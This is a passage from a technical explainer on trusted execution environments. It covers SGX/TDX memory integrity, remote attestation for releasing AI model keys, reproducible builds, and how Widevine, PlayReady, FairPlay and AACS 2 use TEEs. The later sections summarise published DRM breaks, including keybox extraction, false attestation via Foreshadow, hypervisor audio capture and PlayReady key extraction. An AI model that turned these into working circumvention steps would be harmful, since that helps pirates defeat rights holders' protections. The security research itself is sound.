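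Server versions of SGX therefore have no counter tree. They use one spare bit per memory line to record whether an enclave wrote that line. If ordinary software reaches the same memory by a second route and changes a line, the processor detects the change at the enclave's next read and disables SGX. This stops software from altering or replaying enclave memory, but it does not stop someone who controls the memory wires, because they can also set the bit.

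Intel calls protection by access checks alone "logical integrity" and protection with the added code "cryptographic integrity". Its papers give the following picture:

| Attack on memory | Original SGX | Logical integrity (server SGX, TDX) | Cryptographic integrity (server SGX, TDX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, changes or replays it | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads it | Protected | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
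| Physical attacker changes it | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays it | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

AMD likewise aims to resist the theft of chilled memory chips but excludes attacks on the memory wires while the machine is running. In 2025 researchers broke into SGX using devices attached to those wires. Intel (2025) replied that it had never promised its memory encryption would stop such attacks. It said that cryptographic integrity, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, gives additional protection against one of them. "Integrity" in a TEE's description may therefore mean protection only against hostile software.

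### Remote attestation step by step

A remote owner also needs evidence that a machine is using these protections, because any server could claim to be a TEE. Remote attestation provides this evidence. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the parties involved in its RATS architecture, described in *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to trust the attester with. For example, a manufacturer might release an AI model, or the key to it, only to a device that passes verification.

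Suppose an AI company wants to send a model key to a TDX virtual machine in another firm's data centre. The virtual machine is the attester and the AI company is the relying party. The company can run the verifier itself or pay someone else to do it.

The evidence begins at launch, when the hypervisor passes the first pages of the virtual machine to the TDX module, which hashes their contents and positions into a measurement register. AMD's security coprocessor does the same for SEV-SNP. These pages typically contain only startup code, so the launch measurement alone may not identify the program that will handle the model. TDX has further registers that running code can extend with measurements of the kernel, the serving program or the weights, much as a TPM extends its PCRs.

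The verifier then sends a nonce, n. The program in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and requests a report, into which it can put 64 bytes of its own choosing. SHA-512, a standard hash function, produces exactly 64 bytes, so the program can use:

report_data = SHA-512(n || public key)

The processor puts this value into a report with the measurements, the version numbers of the TDX components, and settings such as whether debugging is on. It protects the report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. An Intel enclave on that machine, called the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report with an attestation key. The signed report is called a quote, as with a TPM. Because the enclave signs the report, the processor does not have to calculate slow public-key signatures in hardware. In SEV-SNP, the security coprocessor signs the report directly.

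The verifier follows the certificates back to the chip maker. Intel certifies a key unique to each server, and an enclave on the server uses that key to certify the attestation key. Johnson and colleagues disclose that Intel keeps a copy of the secret from which it derives the server's key. A thief with that secret could forge quotes, so the scheme depends on Intel's security as well as the chip's. AMD derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware cannot produce the key of a newer version.

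A valid signature shows that a genuine processor made the report, but not that the measured software is approved. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of approved software, usually supplied by its publisher. It also checks that debugging is off and that no component is older than the chip maker's current minimum. After fixing a flaw, Intel raises this minimum and servers obtain new attestation keys, a process that Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls trusted computing base recovery. If these checks pass, the verifier signs a result, and the AI company decides under its own rules whether to send the key.

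Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a relying party to get the verifier's result. In the passport model, the attester collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer checks a job applicant's references. In both models, the relying party needs to understand only the verifier's result, not every chip maker's report format. But it has to trust the verifier, and anyone who can change the verifier's list of approved software can get any program approved.

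### Replayed and relayed reports

As in a TPM quote, the nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report made while approved software was still running. A timestamp could serve the same purpose, but many TEEs lack a trusted clock. Even a fresh report can become outdated, since the machine's state can change immediately after signing.

The nonce does not stop a relay attack. An attacker can run two machines, a genuine TEE with the approved program and an ordinary server. The AI company connects to the ordinary server and sends a nonce. The attacker passes the nonce to the TEE, gets a valid report and forwards it to the company. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, but if the company then sends the model key over its existing connection, the key goes to the ordinary server.

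The public key in the report prevents this. The matching private key exists only inside the TEE, so the company uses the public key to encrypt the model key or to set up the encrypted session. The attacker can still forward the messages but cannot read them. This works only if the program never reveals the private key, which the company can establish from the measurement. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, notes that the 64-byte field typically holds just a nonce. In that case, something else has to tie the session to the TEE.

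Binding the session shows that the key reaches a genuine TEE, but not whose building the TEE is in. An approved program would produce the same measurements on a genuine processor in an attacker's workshop as in a guarded data centre. The location matters because memory encryption gives limited protection against a person with physical access. Intel is developing signed statements of ownership to address this problem. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format that lets a verifier link an attested machine to a named owner, such as a cloud company.

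### Source audits and reproducible builds

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is trustworthy. Automata, which maintains open-source attestation software, notes in its *AMD SEV-SNP* documentation that attestation does not prove that an application is free of bugs or that every outside service it uses is trustworthy. For example, a model server that sends its maker a copy of every prompt can still have a valid measurement. If the maker publishes the hash but not the source code, customers can confirm that the maker's program is running but not what it does.

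Someone therefore has to read the code to confirm that it uses the weights only for the AI workload and does not leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's recommendations for the most sensitive models call for code that is specified in advance, audited and signed. Users who cannot audit the program have to trust the model's owner, as well as the hardware, with their data.

The TEE's own software needs auditing too. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, and Google (2023) reviewed the security of TDX, covering attestation, debugging and possible memory corruption. Outsiders cannot inspect the processor's circuits in the same way, so they mostly rely on the manufacturer for those.

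Auditing the source code is still not enough, because a TEE runs and measures the binary file that a compiler makes from it. A company could show auditors clean source code and deploy a binary with something extra in it. Outsiders often cannot check this by compiling the source themselves and comparing the hashes, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates, folder names and other details that vary between computers and change the hash.

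For a reproducible build, the publisher fixes the versions of all the tools and removes the details that vary, so anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. An auditor can then review the source, build the program, calculate the measurement a TEE should report for it, and publish this as a reference value. A customer who sees the same measurement in a quote knows that the server started the code the auditor read. Intel offers the source code of the program that loads the TDX module in its TDX documentation, with instructions for a reproducible build.

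Reproducible builds do not help auditors find bugs, and a malicious compiler could insert the same hidden code into everyone's build. Each new release also has a new hash and needs a new review, which is a heavy burden for AI companies that update their serving software often. Companies that want to keep the software secret can let a few outside auditors examine and build it in private, but customers then have to trust the auditors.

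## How streaming services use TEEs to protect video

A streaming service sends an encrypted film and its key separately. The service's license server gives the key only to devices that meet the service's conditions. DRM systems handle this exchange, and large services typically support three of them: Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. Widevine runs on five billion devices and issues 82 billion licenses a quarter, according to Widevine's *Overview of Technology*.

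On the viewer's device, the content decryption module obtains the key and decrypts the film. If the device has a TEE, the most sensitive parts of the module can run inside it. On many Android phones, the TEE is the secure world of TrustZone.

### From the packager to the license server

The service first encodes the film at several resolutions and cuts each version into short segments. A file called the manifest lists the segments, so the player can switch to a lower resolution when the connection slows down. A program called a packager encrypts the segments with AES, a standard symmetric cipher, using a 128-bit content key. It writes the key's identifier into the file and sends the key itself to the license server.

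Common Encryption, an international standard, lets several DRM systems use the same encrypted file. It has two main modes. The first, cenc, encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the video. The second, cbcs, mixes each 16-byte block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, and leaves some blocks unencrypted to reduce computation. FairPlay accepted only cbcs and PlayReady only cenc, so services had to store two encrypted copies of every film, according to Fora Soft, a video software company. PlayReady added cbcs in October 2017, and one copy now works with all three systems except on older devices.

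The service sends the encrypted segments to a content delivery network, a group of servers that store copies close to viewers. The network never receives the keys, so the service doesn't have to trust the network's operator with the films. The manifest travels unencrypted. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) rates this as a high risk to viewers, because an attacker could substitute a manifest that directs the player to malicious files. The paper recommends that services sign their manifests.

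The service also decides what to encrypt. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, found that Netflix encrypted its video but not its audio. Each soundtrack's download address worked for about 12 hours, and anyone who had it could fetch the audio without an account. Six other services, including Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video, encrypted both.

Services also choose how many keys to use. Rafi and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found Amazon Music had encrypted all 40 million of its songs with one key. Using several keys limits the damage from a leak and lets the service set different rules for different parts, such as the 4K version of a film. However, most services give every viewer of a film the same content keys, because all viewers download the same encrypted file. A key extracted from one badly protected device therefore decrypts that file for everyone.

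When the viewer presses play, the player passes the key identifier to the content decryption module, which creates a license request. The app sends the request to the license server, which checks the viewer's account and the device, then returns a license containing the encrypted content key and the rules for using it. The app carries both messages but cannot read the key.

### Widevine's key ladder

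Widevine delivers the content key through a key ladder, a chain of keys in which each key protects the next. Google shares its current documentation only with licensees, according to Google's *Widevine*, so the reconstruction by Patat and colleagues remains the most detailed public account. They reverse-engineered Widevine on four of Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, starting with the version that runs in the TEE because it contained readable debugging messages, while the software-only version was deliberately hard to read.

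The ladder begins with the keybox, a 128-byte record that the manufacturer installs at the factory. It contains a 32-byte device identifier, a 16-byte (128-bit) device key that is Widevine's root of trust, a 72-byte token for requesting further keys, a 4-byte marker and a 4-byte checksum.

The device first uses this key to obtain an RSA key pair, usually only once. The module uses the device key to derive a 128-bit encryption key and two 256-bit keys for authentication codes, one for requests and one for responses. It sends a request with a nonce to a provisioning server, which returns a 2048-bit RSA private key encrypted under the derived encryption key. The module checks the nonce and the authentication code and decrypts the RSA key. It then re-encrypts the RSA key under a key unique to that device's TEE and stores it on the phone's ordinary file system.

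To play a film, the module signs a license request with the RSA key. The license server creates a session key and encrypts it with the matching public key, so only that device can recover it. The device and the server each derive three more keys from the session key, again one for encryption and two for authentication. The server encrypts the content key with the derived encryption key. The module checks the license, decrypts the content key and uses it to decrypt the film.

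| Key | How the device gets it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Device key (128 bits) | The manufacturer installs it in the keybox | Delivery of the RSA key, through keys derived from the device key |
| Device RSA key (2048 bits) | A provisioning server sends it, usually once | Delivery of the session key; it also signs license requests |
| Session key | The license server sends it with the license | Delivery of the content key, through keys derived from the session key |
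| Derived keys (one of 128 bits, two of 256 bits) | The module calculates a set from the device key and another from the session key | The secrecy of the next key, and the integrity of requests and responses |
| Content key (128 bits) | The license server sends it in the license | The film |

Each content key comes with a 16-byte key control block that holds a marker, the nonce from the request, the key's lifetime and 32 bits that specify usage rights and protection against rollback. The module rejects the content key if the block fails its checks. It also deletes the nonce after loading the keys, which prevents replays. The server can later send a refresh message that extends the key's lifetime but cannot change the key or its usage rights.

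The factory key never encrypts the film, because every device has to receive the same file. It could encrypt the content keys, but it is symmetric, so every streaming service would need a secret copy of every phone's factory key. With RSA, a license server needs only the public key. The provisioning server can also replace an RSA key without changing the keybox. Using RSA keeps the factory key out of everyday use, but it doesn't limit the damage if someone extracts the factory key. Patat and colleagues call this the most severe compromise, because the attacker can then work down the key ladder to the content keys.

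The license request includes the phone's model, its software build and the version of the module. The request's signature shows that it came from a device with a recognized key, but the request does not include a fresh measurement of the running software, as a remote attestation would. Widevine relies instead on a secure bootloader that starts only signed system software. Rafi and colleagues explain that on devices that use a TEE, the chain of checks must also cover Widevine's components inside the TEE.

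Desktop browsers have a shorter key ladder. Patat and colleagues found that it starts with the RSA key, which Google hides in the module using white-box cryptography, a method of merging a key into a program's calculations to make the key hard to extract.

### Security levels and picture quality

Some devices can't run the whole process in a TEE, so DRM systems assign each device a security level. The levels differ mainly in which steps the hardware protects.

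| Level | What the TEE protects | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | Keys, decryption and video processing | The app handles only encrypted video |
| Widevine L2 | Keys and decryption | The decoder receives decrypted video in the normal world |
| Widevine L3 | Nothing | Software handles the keys, decryption and decoding |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Keys, decryption and decrypted video, both compressed and uncompressed | The app handles only encrypted video |
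| PlayReady SL2000 | Nothing is required | Software may handle everything |

L2 protects the keys but exposes the decrypted, still compressed film, which is the copy pirates most want. Android does not offer L2. PlayReady also has SL150, an unprotected level that developers use for testing.

L3 and SL2000 usually depend on making the software hard to analyse. For example, Windows protects video in software with code checks, obfuscation and white-box cryptography, according to Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*. These measures can only delay a device owner who controls the operating system.

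The manufacturer embeds a certificate in each PlayReady device that states the device's security level. Microsoft requires a security review for SL3000, which either an outside laboratory or the component's maker can do. The license server reads the certificate and can refuse a license or send one for a lower resolution. It also writes a minimum level into each license, and a device below that level will not use the license, as Microsoft's *Security Level* describes. The server's check depends on the certificate being genuine, and the device's check depends on its software being unaltered.

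On Android, an L3 device reports that it is ready only for standard definition, according to Google's *How to determine if Android device is security Level 1*. Netflix requires L1 for HD on phones, and ASUS warns that unlocking a phone leaves it with only L3. When some Pixel phones dropped from L1 to L3 after updates, Netflix limited them to 540p, according to XDA Developers' *Some Google Pixel users face issues with HD Netflix playback*.

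The limits differ on other platforms. Microsoft says that software versions of PlayReady are approved for 720p and 1080p, and that it introduced SL3000 for 4K and for films released early to home viewers. Software protection can therefore be enough for 1080p on one platform but only 540p on another, so the limits seem to reflect agreements with the studios as well as technical differences. Fora Soft reports that the studios' standard clause for 4K calls for Widevine L1 or PlayReady SL3000.

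Chrome on Windows lacked hardware protection for video until autumn 2025, when Google added support for PlayReady SL3000 on suitable Windows 11 computers (Axinom, *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows*). Android Authority (2026) reported that by August 2026 Netflix was offering 4K in Chrome on Windows, although Chrome on the Mac remained limited to 1080p.

### The secure video path and the display link

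Decrypted video still has to get from the TEE to the screen. An uncompressed 4K frame takes up about 12 megabytes in a common format, so a film at 24 frames per second produces about 300 megabytes every second. Devices decode the video with dedicated hardware, and the TEE's protection has to extend to that hardware.

A secure video path protects decrypted video by restricting access to the memory that holds it. The decrypted segments go into memory that the decoder can read but the operating system cannot. The decoder writes the finished frames into similarly restricted memory, and the display hardware reads them from there. The app can pause the film or move its window without access to the picture. The memory restrictions also block screen-recording programs, which often capture only a black rectangle.

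In Chromebooks with 11th- and 12th-generation Intel Core processors, a separate security processor provides the TEE, and a protected path in the graphics hardware decrypts and decodes the video in real time, at 4K and higher. According to Intel's *Bring Premium Protected Content to Chrome OS* (2022), earlier Chromebooks usually received 480p video, and at best 720p or 1080p, because of their DRM level, not their processing power.

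Video can also be copied from the cable to an external display. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts the signal on this link. The sending device first authenticates the display, and HDCP can revoke the keys of compromised equipment, as the GNU Project's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom* notes in criticizing the system. A DRM license can require HDCP for playback.

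Netflix requires HDCP version 2.2 for 4K on a Windows computer with an external display. If several displays are active, all of them must meet this requirement, because the computer could otherwise send the same picture to an unprotected one. If any part of the chain does not meet the requirements, Netflix lowers the stream to 1080p, according to Payne (2026) in *Netflix finally unlocks 4K streaming in Chrome on Windows 11*.

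### FairPlay

FairPlay delivers keys in a similar way, but the device creates the session key. It generates a random 128-bit key for each request and encrypts it with the streaming service's public key, together with a value that prevents the replay of old responses. The service's key server uses the session key to encrypt its reply, which contains the content key and its expiry time. FairPlay decrypts the reply and the film, sends the video straight to the decoder and enforces HDCP.

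Rafi and colleagues could not determine whether FairPlay uses the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, and recommended that it do so. Apple has since released a new version of its development kit, FairPlay Streaming SDK 26, which the DRM vendor BuyDRM calls the most significant change for developers since 2015.

### Secret keys and enforceable rules

The TEE keeps a DRM system's keys and decrypted frames confidential by hiding them from the operating system. Enforcing license rules depends on integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the DRM module. Once a device has the content key, encryption can't enforce a 48-hour rental because the key still works after 48 hours, so the rental ends only if the module stops using it.

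The viewer must therefore be unable to change the license, the module, the clock or the stored record of what has happened. Widevine protects the license with an authentication code, and PlayReady protects it with a digital signature, so the viewer cannot edit the expiry time. The TEE prevents the device's owner from removing the expiry check from the module.

The clock is harder to protect because most devices let their owners set the time. A viewer could set the clock back to keep watching a film after its license expires. PlayReady has offered a clock service inside the TEE since 2016, according to Microsoft's version history.

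A viewer might also copy a device's stored licenses at the start of a rental and restore them after it ends, much as an attacker can restore the old state of a firmware TPM. Widevine's control block includes anti-rollback bits to guard against this. FairPlay addresses a different kind of rollback, in which an attacker makes the device use an older, weaker version of its security. The device tells the key server which versions it supports, and FairPlay uses the latest compatible one.

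The server can enforce some rules itself, such as checking that a viewer has paid or is in the right country. It can also limit simultaneous viewing by issuing licenses that soon expire. With a FairPlay lease, each device occupies one of the account's slots and must keep renewing its lease. If it doesn't, the server frees the slot and FairPlay stops the film. But with a rental, a film that is already playing when its key expires may continue to the end.

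When a viewer watches offline, the device alone must enforce the license. Google removed offline licenses from Widevine's desktop browser module with Chrome 140 in September 2025, according to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*. This software-only module therefore no longer has to store a key and enforce its expiry without a server's help.

Integrity failures usually do less harm than confidentiality failures, because a viewer who defeats an expiry check can keep watching on one device but does not get a copy to share.

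### Revoking devices

License servers also refuse devices and modules that are known to be compromised. Widevine revokes individual devices daily and, since 2023, has revoked whole device series monthly. According to Axinom, Widevine deactivated all earlier versions of its desktop browser module in January 2026. Viewers with outdated browsers could then no longer play protected films unless the streaming service chose to accept the risk.

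PlayReady has tightened its checks as well. Version 4.7, from August 2025, added validation of a second signature on device certificates, and Microsoft gave license server operators six months to install the update, according to Axinom's *PlayReady API*. Version 4.8, from April 2026, introduced a new list of revoked certificates, Fora Soft reports. A streaming service can apply such a list the next time a device requests a license, but it cannot recover a film that someone has already copied.

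### Ultra HD Blu-ray on personal computers

A Blu-ray player holds long-lived device keys and uses them to work out the key for each film, rather than requesting a new license for every disc. On a personal computer, the owner could search the player's memory for these keys, so version 2 of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the DRM for 4K discs, required a TEE. Playback needed Intel SGX to protect the keys and HDCP 2.2 to protect the display link, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022).

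CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only licensed software player. It needed Windows 10 and a seventh- to tenth-generation Intel processor, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues reverse-engineered PowerDVD in *SGX.Fail* (2022) and found that it used one enclave to obtain the keys and another to use them.

When the viewer presses play, PowerDVD checks that SGX is working and looks for an encrypted key file on the computer. If there is none, it starts the first enclave, which contacts CyberLink's server and performs a remote attestation. The server sends the signed report to Intel for verification. If the report passes, the server sends the AACS keys, encrypted under a fixed key built into the enclave.

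The first enclave then seals the keys to CyberLink's identity as a developer rather than to its own exact measurement, so any enclave on that computer that CyberLink has signed can unseal them. This lets the second enclave use the keys, and the viewer doesn't have to download them again for every disc.

The second enclave contains the AACS 2 algorithms. SGX does not normally hide an enclave's code, but the organization behind AACS had kept the specification secret and required companies to hide their implementations, so CyberLink encrypted most of this enclave on disk. A small loader inside the enclave unseals the decryption key, which arrived with the AACS keys, and decrypts the rest of the code in place.

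Secret code is less of a problem in video streaming than in a cloud service that handles customers' data, because the studios and their licensing body are the ones who need to trust the player, and they can inspect it under contract. The viewer has to run the player without being able to see what it does.

On phones, a Widevine license server accepts a key that the device received earlier, while CyberLink's server for PowerDVD releases its keys after checking a measurement of the enclave. This method, called attested key release, lets a company deliver secrets to a general-purpose computer that left the factory without them. It also makes playback depend on SGX. Ultra HD discs cannot play on Core processors from the 11th generation onward because Intel removed SGX from them.

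## Where hardware-backed DRM has failed, and what it costs device owners

Researchers have bypassed hardware-backed DRM several times without breaking its encryption. They found a bug in code inside a TEE, a server that gave keys to outdated computers, device certificates that Microsoft could not revoke effectively, and an unprotected audio path to the speakers. In each case, the attacker had the powers of the device's owner, the adversary DRM is designed to resist.

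### A bug inside the TEE

A TEE does not fix bugs in the code it protects. In *Wideshears*, Zhao (2021) found one in the Widevine code that runs in the secure world of a Google Pixel 4 XL, on Qualcomm's version of TrustZone. To have video decrypted, a player sends the secure world a block of data and a separate description of where each piece begins. The Widevine code did not check that these positions were inside the block, so a false description made it copy data to or from other memory.

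Zhao used another flaw, which revealed memory addresses, to help take control of the Widevine program and read the phone's full L1 keybox, the record at the top of Widevine's key ladder. The attack ran entirely in software but required the privileges of Android's DRM service, which ordinary apps do not have.

Qualcomm's TEE is closed, and retail phones do not normally allow anyone to debug it. This secrecy slowed Zhao's work but did not prevent it. Zhao often had to guess what the program was doing from an error code alone.

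A software update can repair this kind of bug, but it can't make a copied keybox secret again. The manufacturer installed the device key at the factory, so Google's main remedy is to revoke the phone.

### Outdated computers that still received keys

An attestation report can show that a computer has a known flaw, but the company that receives the report has to act on it. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the server run by CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, sent the AACS 2 keys to unpatched computers even though Intel's attestation service had marked those computers as out of date.

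The researchers used Foreshadow, a published attack on SGX, to extract the attestation key from their own unpatched computer. With this key, they could falsely attest that any program was running in a genuine enclave. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading program outside SGX, and CyberLink's server accepted the false attestation and sent the keys. The team added AACS 2 support to the open-source player VLC and played an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux computer without SGX. The same keys would let someone copy discs.

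CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept computers with outdated firmware. Intel fixes SGX flaws through firmware updates, which each manufacturer has to test on each of its products. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six serious flaws across six manufacturers and found that updates took about 52 days after a flaw became public to cover half of the product lines. Customers then usually had to install the update themselves. Requiring SGX had already limited PowerDVD to a small range of computers, according to the project's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*. Refusing unpatched computers would have shut out many of the remaining customers.

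The researchers reported the problem to Intel and CyberLink before publishing and helped CyberLink handle it, but they expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched computers. They considered AACS 2 itself well designed and blamed its defeat on its dependence on SGX.

CyberLink encrypted the AACS 2 enclave, but it also shipped an unprotected file with almost the same code, apparently a debugging module left in by mistake.

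### Device identities that are hard to revoke

Anyone who obtains the private keys behind a device's certificate can make another computer pose as that device and receive content keys.

In 2022, Security Explorations, a one-person research lab, used the identity of a set-top box from the pay-television company Canal+ in software that imitated the box, requested licenses and decrypted films. Microsoft agreed that the certificate was compromised but did not revoke it until August 2024. Security Explorations then got its software working again in less than an hour by using an identity from a Windows PC.

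Canal+'s license server had no connection with Windows, but it accepted the new certificate because both certificates led back to the same Microsoft root key. By default, a PlayReady server does not authenticate clients any further. Microsoft had considered this in 2022 and decided it was not a bug.

Windows has hundreds of millions of such identities. Their certificates have no expiry date, and their unique identifier field contains only zeros, which makes it harder to pick out the compromised ones. Refusing all of these identities would cut off every paying customer who watches on a Windows computer.

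Attackers can also obtain new identities. According to Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues* (2025), the Microsoft service that issues certificates to Windows computers does not fully check that a computer exists. The lab obtained a certificate for an invented device and found no apparent limit on the number it could request, so someone whose certificate is revoked could request another.

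These findings are Security Explorations' own account, and the lab was in a dispute with Microsoft over payment for its research. The replacement identities also came from PlayReady's software-only version, whose keys are easier to extract than those in a TEE.

Hardware keys have been exposed too. According to a 2025 talk at the security conference Recon, hardware DRM keys are sometimes easier to obtain than people might expect. The talk covered failures in a smart TV that used TrustZone and in Intel's protected path for audio and video. In June 2024, a Microsoft engineer revealed part of PlayReady's design by attaching a large file of internal code, including libraries for the hardware version, to a public forum post. Security Explorations reported the leak, and Microsoft removed the post within 12 hours but left the file online for another two weeks.

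Deciding whether to revoke keys is hardest when a leak affects a whole model of television or phone, because the DRM company must either keep trusting keys that pirates may have or reduce service for owners who did nothing wrong.

### Sound that leaves the TEE

Protected video can stay in restricted memory until it reaches the display hardware, but sound usually cannot. Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026) presented DReaMcatcher in *Now Playing in Plaintext*. This tool from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam captures decrypted audio under the highest security levels of both Widevine and PlayReady. The published paper is *Digital Hole*, from the 2026 European Conference on Computer Systems.

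In the PlayReady design that DReaMcatcher attacks, the TEE is in the computer's GPU. Speakers and headphones connect to a separate audio device that cannot decrypt anything, so the sound must leave the TEE unencrypted and pass through ordinary memory to reach that device. DReaMcatcher runs as a hypervisor underneath Windows, copies the sound from this memory, and hides itself from the DRM software.

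The tool recovered audio from all eight services and apps in the published list. Only two used hardware-backed DRM: Netflix in Microsoft's Edge browser (PlayReady SL3000) and Netflix in Chrome (Widevine L1). The other six, which included lossless music from Spotify and Apple Music, used Widevine L3, Spotify's own system or systems that the researchers had not identified.

The attacker needs full control of the computer, which its owner normally has, but no special equipment. DReaMcatcher doesn't extract keys or depend on a bug that a vendor could patch. The researchers disclosed the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in June 2026. They wrote that L1 had had no known vulnerabilities before their work, but Zhao had recovered an L1 keybox five years earlier.

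This method does not work on protected video, because the secure video path keeps decrypted frames out of memory that the hypervisor can read. On phones and other devices with Arm chips, a hardware firewall enforces this even if an attacker controls the operating system (How Tech, 2026, *Protected DMA-bufs*). On a PC, the GPU both decrypts the video and sends it to the screen.

Ruytenberg and colleagues considered several ways to protect sound as well, and found problems with all of them:

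| Remedy | Problem |
|---|---|
| Send protected sound only through HDMI connections with HDCP | Most speakers and headphones could not play it |
| Build a TEE into the audio device | All current audio devices would become obsolete |
| Make the audio device prove its integrity through attestation | This is complex, and would also make all current devices obsolete |
| Decrypt the stream in a confidential virtual machine | Most consumer processors do not support one |
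| Detect hypervisors and debuggers | Skilled attackers can avoid detection, and such checks can threaten users' privacy and security |

Illegal copying of a film's soundtrack harms a studio much less than copying of the picture, and Netflix has in the past left its audio unencrypted. Protecting audio matters more to a music service because sound is its whole product.

### What hardware adds

Attacks on software-only DRM usually yield the whole film. *Looney Tunes* (2021), a study of Indian music services, lists early breaks of Widevine L3. The researcher David Buchanan announced one in January 2019, and Fidus Information Security then reported decrypting a Netflix episode. Neither published a working tool. According to Neodyme, a security company, people have since broken L3 many times, often by using administrator access to read the device key from a running phone. *Breaking Widevine L3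 in Android* describes an attack that recovers this key and can then decrypt everything the phone later receives from a streaming service.

An attacker may not need a decryption key. Roudot and Sabt (2026) intercepted what Widevine's software module returns to desktop browsers after decryption. The module returned compressed audio, which they could save directly. In a common configuration, it returned compressed video too. Otherwise it returned decoded frames, which they compressed again with almost no loss of quality. They built a tool that saves Widevine-protected films on Windows and Linux and tested it on premium streaming services.

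In an earlier attack, Roudot and Sabt (2025, *Narrowbeer*) repeatedly reused the same Widevine license on different desktop computers, which broke the license rules but not the secrecy of the keys.

PlayReady's software version on Windows had similar weaknesses. Security Explorations extracted content keys from the Windows process that handles protected video and used them to decrypt 1080p films. For a short time, this process hid each key only by combining it with a fixed 128-bit number. The lab found one such number in all the Windows 10 versions it tested and another in all the Windows 11 versions. Microsoft had not changed the Windows 10 number by that system's last regular update in October 2025, more than a year after it learned of the attack.

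The lab also recovered keys from PlayReady's white-box cryptography and extracted the private keys that identify a Windows computer to license servers. The project took one researcher about nine months.

Hardware protection would have blocked these attacks, but the services did not require it. Security Explorations tested Amazon Prime Video, Canal+ Online, HBO Max, Netflix and Sky Showtime, according to heise online's *Researcher extracts DRM key from Microsoft and downloads Netflix movies*. It could switch hardware protection off, and the services then sent licenses for the software version. Hardware therefore protects only the versions of a film that a service refuses to send to software-only devices, often only the 4K version.

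To get the keys or the picture from a TEE, an attacker needs a flaw in the protected code, a way to extract secrets from the chip, or a leaked key. Most viewers lack the skill to do this, but a film's owner has to worry about the most skilled attacker.

A serious break in hardware DRM also takes longer to fix than one in software. *Steal This Movie*, a 2013 paper by Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, calls hardware DRM brittle and gives the leak of HDCP's master keys as an example. Google could retire its old desktop Widevine modules by making viewers update their browsers, but replacing a compromised chip means buying a new device.

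### Why one copy is enough

Someone who extracts a film can save it without encryption, and every later copy will play on any device, free of the DRM. A system that stops 99.9% of viewers from copying a film can therefore still fail completely if one of the others shares a copy.

Suppose each of n devices has an independent chance p of giving up the film. The chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

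If p is one in a million and a service has five million devices, P is about 99.3%. In practice, failures are not independent, since one flaw often affects every device of the same model, but the example shows why a low failure rate per device is not enough for a mass-market service. An AI company that sends its weights to 5,000 equally secure servers would face a risk of about 0.5%. A single leak would do just as much damage, but the company has far fewer machines to watch.

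Pirates can also share the content key instead of the film. Security Explorations found that services reused keys beyond the license period. A Canal+ license lasted a month, but one film's key was the same in March and May 2024. Live television channels kept their keys for weeks, whereas satellite television changes its keys every ten seconds. Canal+ let anyone download its encrypted files, so a person with the key could watch without a subscription. The lab points out that the attack requires only one dishonest subscriber, who pays perhaps 10 to 15 euros a month.

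Services can watermark copies of a film to help trace a leak to an account or device, but only after the leak has happened. Watermarking is less useful when people share only the decryption key, and several subscribers might combine their copies to remove or garble the mark.

DRM can still make copying difficult for ordinary subscribers and delay a leak, which is worth something to a studio while a film is new.

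### Identifiers and privacy

The identifier that a DRM server uses to recognize a device can also be used to track the device's owner. Ruytenberg and colleagues warn that websites can obtain a DRM identifier and pass it to advertising and analytics networks. With software DRM, users can get a new identifier by creating a new browser profile. With hardware DRM on a PC, the identifier comes from the TEE's public key, and users can change it only by replacing the GPU.

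Rights holders need identifiers to revoke compromised devices and trace leaks. The Windows certificates whose identifier is all zeros show how hard both tasks are without a usable one. To trace leaks, each streaming service could see a different identifier instead of every website seeing the same one. This would let the service investigate its own subscribers without helping other companies link their activity.

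Intel tried a more private approach in the version of SGX that PowerDVD used. Each processor could sign a report as a member of a group without revealing which processor it was. But each revoked processor added to the work of checking a report. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that revoking about 720,000 processors in one group would make each attestation take around an hour. They estimated that an attacker could cause this for about $36 million.

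### Legal limits on research

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical protection on copyrighted works. Researchers who study DRM often have to bypass this protection. Hewlett-Packard invoked the law against the research group SnoSoft in 2002, and by 2016 companies had brought more than fifty court cases against researchers.

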